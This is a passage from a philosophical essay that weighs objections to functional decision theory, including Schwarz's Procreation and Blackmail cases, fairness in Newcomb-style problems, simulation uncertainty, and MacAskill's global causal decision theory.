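That conclusion depends on holding your answer for an empty box fixed while you vary your answer for a box with a bomb in it. On the linked-answers reading of FDT, supposing that you answer "Right" for the bomb might also change your answer for the empty box to "Right". The predictor would then have forecast Right, and you would have been almost certain to lose $100. If you value your life at $10 million, a chance of one in ten billion billion that the answers change together is enough to make Left the better output. You would then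 burn to death because taking Left saves you $100 when there is no bomb, which is Schwarz's cross-problem payoff in its least attractive form.

If the simulation sees a bomb too, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. Dai thinks a selfish person would then take Right, because she could lose her life by taking Left if she is real and has nothing to lose if she is the simulation. UDT doesn't include this special concern for oneself, so it recommends Left.

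### Like father, like son

Donald's readiness to refuse at least protects Donald. Schwarz points out that an FDT agent also counts benefits that her own dispositions did not produce, as in his case Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant probability that he wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children.

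Suppose never existing is worth 0, a miserable life 40 and a happy life 100, and let *p* be the chance that his existence depends on the answer he shares with his father. Under FDT, "have children" is then worth 40 and "remain childless" is worth (1 − *p*) × 100, so FDT recommends having children only if *p* is above 0.6. A "significant" probability of 30% would be too low, since remaining childless would then be worth 70. As with Blackmail, Schwarz's case can arise, but only within limits he doesn't state.

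When the problem does arise, an FDT agent lives miserably and a CDT agent with the same father lives happily. Schwarz adds in a comment that he can't see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. A reader objected in January 2022 that the two agents face different problems, because the CDT agent can remain childless and live well, while the FDT agent would never exist if he remained childless. Heighn, a blogger who defends FDT, also objects, calling the case unfair. Heighn argues that an FDT agent whose father follows FDT can't do better than have children, so the agent fares badly because he follows FDT and not because of any decision he makes.

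In a revised case, Procreation*, the father follows whichever theory his son follows. An FDT father has a son, who is miserable, while a CDT father remains childless. FDT leads by 40 to 0, but only because the fathers acted differently. If both sons had FDT fathers, the CDT son would be better off by 60. If both had CDT fathers, neither would be born. An engineer who could design only the son, after the father had chosen, would have no reason to give him FDT.

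James raises a different objection, that the father can't have faced the same choice. The son's argument for having children is that his own existence depends on it. The father would need the same argument about *his* father, and so on back. An earlier commenter, artifax, had followed the regress to an ancestor who has no such reason, remains childless and so has no descendants to consider the question. James concludes that the two decisions must differ, and that any difference removes the "entanglement" between them.

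Schwarz answers that he said only that the son has reason to believe his father faced the same choice, not that the father did. That is a fair reading of his case, and a reasonable belief can be false. The regress is also less damaging than it looks, because if no member of the family can tell whether he is the first, they all have the same input, and FDT can recommend having children to every one of them.

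But James's last step assumes an answer to Schwarz's question about P and P′. If the father's and son's problems differ, the son may ignore his father's choice only if FDT's answer to one problem stays fixed when he supposes a different answer to the other. On the linked-answers reading, it might not. A faint link wouldn't matter here, since *p* has to exceed 0.6. But a defender who lets similar problems share an answer, as the gym case seems to require, can't rule out a link that strong between a father and son in almost the same position.

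### Which dilemma is at hand?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT appears superior wherever the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They call such problems fair. The manuscript that Schwarz refereed referred to "actual and counterfactual behavior". That wording suits Blackmail better, because if an agent would refuse to pay but never receives a letter, her refusal is only counterfactual.

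Whether FDT breaks this standard by counting the threats Fiona avoids depends on when the dilemma begins. If it begins when she opens the letter, the outcome depends only on whether she pays, so the problem is fair, but Fiona ends up $999,000 worse off than a CDT agent and the claim of superiority is false. If it begins when the blackmailer makes her prediction, the outcome depends on what Fiona does or would do on receiving a letter, so the problem is again fair, and Fiona does best. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly intend the longer dilemma, and by their standard she may count the threats she avoids. She breaks Schwarz's standard, because he holds the arrival of the letter fixed. He describes the reading that favours FDT as "very special and peculiar" and tailored to the theory. A CDT agent could equally say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends on what is already in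 the box.

The longer dilemma also makes it harder to exclude the cases where FDT's losses are said to be unfair. In an addition to his 2018 post, Schwarz refers readers to "an even more obvious case" in which CDT agents do better, presumably Newcomb's Revenge, where a demon gives a million to people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. Schwarz expects the complaint that this is unfair, and replies that the demon in the original problem does the same thing for people disposed to take one box.

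In Newcomb's problem, though, you can earn the million by predictably taking only one of the boxes in front of you, whereas in Newcomb's Revenge nothing you might do with the boxes has any bearing on whether you get it. The fairness clause, as worded, makes Newcomb's Revenge unfair because the outcome depends on behaviour in another dilemma. But if a coin toss decides which problem you will face, and the dilemma begins with the toss, then both problems are part of a single, fair dilemma. FDT can handle this combined dilemma, because an agent who knows about the coin will take Newcomb's Revenge into account when she answers Newcomb's problem. She does badly only if she never suspected that the second demon existed, in which case her beliefs were inaccurate.

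*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* instead defends FDT with a symmetry argument. If the demon works by simulation, the simulated agent must believe she is in the original Newcomb problem, so the demon must deceive her. Once we allow deception, every theory loses in some cases. In "Newcomb's Apology", a predictor simulates your choice in Newcomb's problem and fills the box if you take only one. FDT agents leave with $1,001,000 and CDT agents with $1,000, exactly the reverse of Newcomb's Revenge. The reversal shows that neither case tells us much by itself, but not that deception makes them unfair, since a demon could work out your answer from a description of how you reason, without simulating anybody.

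The critics are right that it is easy to construct cases in which agents are rewarded or punished for their decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* makes this point against Yudkowsky and Soares, and *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reader of the latter objected that one can construct a hostile world for any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares agree. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", which tells you to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet and does very well if a predictor rewards only its followers. But they hold that Newcomb's predictor rewards agents for their choice, not for their theory.

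A commenter on Schwarz's blog, D, found a case that doesn't fit neatly into these categories. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. In the version that Schwarz worked out from D's comment, she had read about FDT before paying him and concluded that it would recommend returning the $9. This amused her so much that she paid $20 instead of $10. If Fred follows FDT, he reasons that he ends up with $11 if he returns the money and $10 if he doesn't, so he returns it. If he follows CDT, he keeps all $20. Alice doesn't know or care which theory he follows, so D considers her behaviour fair by any normal definition.

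But it isn't fair by the definition Yudkowsky and Soares give. What Alice pays depends on FDT's answer, which isn't Fred's own behaviour if he follows CDT. In a footnote, they discuss a similar difficulty, where somebody keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while agents who follow other theories may escape punishment. They suggest comparing her result with a CDT agent's result in a game where the copy is of *him*, though they don't know how to construct such counterparts in general. We can easily construct them for Procreation and for Alice by letting the father follow CDT, or letting Alice consult CDT. CDT would tell Fred to keep the $9, so Alice would pay only $10.

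| | FDT agent | CDT agent in the same surroundings | CDT agent when the surroundings depend on CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procreation | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Alice and Fred | $11 | $20 | $10 |

FDT does worse than the middle column and better than the last one. So the revision that turned Procreation into Procreation* is the repair the footnote proposes. It produces a fair comparison between two theories, each in a world arranged to match it. But a particular son or Fred lives in only one of those worlds, where he would be better off with CDT.

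### Might she be hypothetical?

A defender called dxu, whose reply a reader brought to Schwarz's attention in 2020, thinks Schwarz has misunderstood who is making the choice. In some problems, the outcome depends on what you would do in a situation that never arises, and the problem can be described from the point of view of the person in that situation. So the "you" being blackmailed may not be the real you. If you pay, it almost certainly is, but if you refuse, it is very probably a hypothetical version of you whose refusal keeps the real you from being blackmailed.

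Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He understands what dxu means, but finds no argument that it is relevant to rational choice.

The suggestion makes better sense if the blackmailer predicts by running a conscious simulation, because the agent might then be the simulation. But a CDT agent can take account of this too, if he cares what happens to his real counterpart. Suppose the demand is $1,000, the threatened harm is $1,000,000, and the simulation can't tell that it is one. If the agent expects his counterpart to pay, he is equally likely to be real or simulated. Refusing would save his counterpart $1,000 if he is the simulation, but would cost him a further $999,000 if he is real, so he pays. If he expects his counterpart to refuse, he is almost certainly the simulation, because real refusers hardly ever receive letters. Paying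 would then bring on a threat that costs his counterpart $1,000,000, so he refuses. Each expectation leads him to make the choice he expects of his counterpart. Uncertainty about being a simulation can therefore lead a CDT agent to refuse, but it doesn't guarantee that he will, and it gives him no reason to refuse if the blackmailer predicts from gossip.

The same issue divides Heighn and a blogger called omnizoid, who argued about FDT in a series of posts. Their sharpest example is a being who creates people only if it predicts that, once they exist, they will cut off their own legs. Its predictions are almost always right, and existing without legs is better than not existing. Heighn thinks you should cut off your legs, because your decision procedure makes the decision twice, once in the predictor's head and once in your own, and you wouldn't exist if it had decided otherwise in the predictor's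 head. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid argues that people make decisions only after they exist, when there is no chance that keeping their legs will stop them from having existed. One commenter suggested that the dispute comes down to whether you can be mistaken about your own existence. On that view, Heighn has a point if you might exist only in the predictor's deliberations, and omnizoid does if you can be certain that you are real.

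### Judging acts and judging agents

Heighn argues that whether it is wise to do X and whether you should want to be an agent who does X are the same question, because nobody can do X without having a decision procedure that does X. omnizoid thinks the two questions have different answers whenever somebody hands out the reward before the act. For example, by the time you can cut off your legs, you already have everything that your willingness to do it could bring you.

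Heighn's argument shows that doing X and being someone who does X go together. It doesn't follow that whatever makes it good to *be* such a person is also a reason to act. A defender couldn't accept Heighn's principle without restriction either. If Newcomb's Revenge is common enough, it is better to be someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the principle then makes it wise to take them there because of what that disposition earns in a different problem. Heighn could restrict the principle to fair problems, but would first have to settle where one dilemma ends and the next begins.

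MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are inconsistent about what they evaluate. They discuss which agents get more utility, how theories perform when people face a dilemma repeatedly, and what an agent would receive in worlds other than her own. He distinguishes a *criterion of rightness*, which says what makes an act right, from a *decision procedure*, which people can follow. In chess, the criterion for winning is checkmate, but you will play better if you follow rules such as not bringing your queen out too early. On his reading, CDT and EDT are criteria for acts, while FDT judges acts by whether they fit the best procedure, so the theories aren't really rivals. The best procedure also depends on the world. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be great news that a beloved daughter followed FDT, but MacAskill would hope she followed another theory if he lived where people burned FDT agents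 at the stake.

He would rather apply CDT to everything, including what sort of person to be. On this "global" CDT, the right act in a prisoner's dilemma is to defect, but the right sort of person to be may still be one who cooperates, if other people can tell what sort of person you are. Likewise, it may be right to be someone who refuses blackmailers, so Donald has a reason to become stubborn before he meets Stormy, and a reason to pay if he has failed to. Global CDT doesn't change the verdict in Procreation or in the case of the being who creates legless people, because nothing a person becomes can affect whether somebody created him.

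Demski thinks FDT calls the very separation of levels into question. By their own standards, CDT and EDT agents who could choose a procedure for later problems would in many cases choose FDT, whereas FDT agents would keep FDT. He thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should take the best acts. Demski also offers an interpretation in MacAskill's own terms, on which FDT evaluates "the output of the algorithm given these inputs". That seems to be the most accurate description of equation (4). It also shows why FDT can't avoid Schwarz's question, since evaluating one output requires knowing what happens to the others.

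Omnizoid takes the profession's rejection of functional decision theory as further evidence that the theory is crazy as well as false, and says that perhaps one published academic paper defends it. There is at least one, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in the *Journal of Philosophy*. The number of supporters is little evidence of whether an argument is good, particularly when the two sides partly disagree about what to call rational.

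Some sympathisers now try to end that disagreement by presenting FDT as a theory of commitment. Everyone accepts that if you could bind yourself to refuse before the blackmailer made her prediction, you should. These sympathisers propose that you bind yourself now, permanently, to do whatever it would have been good to have bound yourself to do. When the letter arrives, you refuse out of loyalty to your earlier self, and you can admit that refusing is irrational considered by itself. The recommendations are meant to be the same as FDT's, including in the bomb case, without requiring anyone to believe that a choice can change the past.

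This fits Blackmail well, because Donald exists before Stormy decides and could have made the commitment in time. It fits Procreation badly, because no commitment the son makes can come before his father's choice, so he has to ask what he would have committed himself to before he was born. The commitment covers other people only under further assumptions. If Fiona's twin has slightly different evidence or goals, Fiona can't know whether cooperating was worth committing to unless she knows what her twin would have done if Fiona had committed to defecting.
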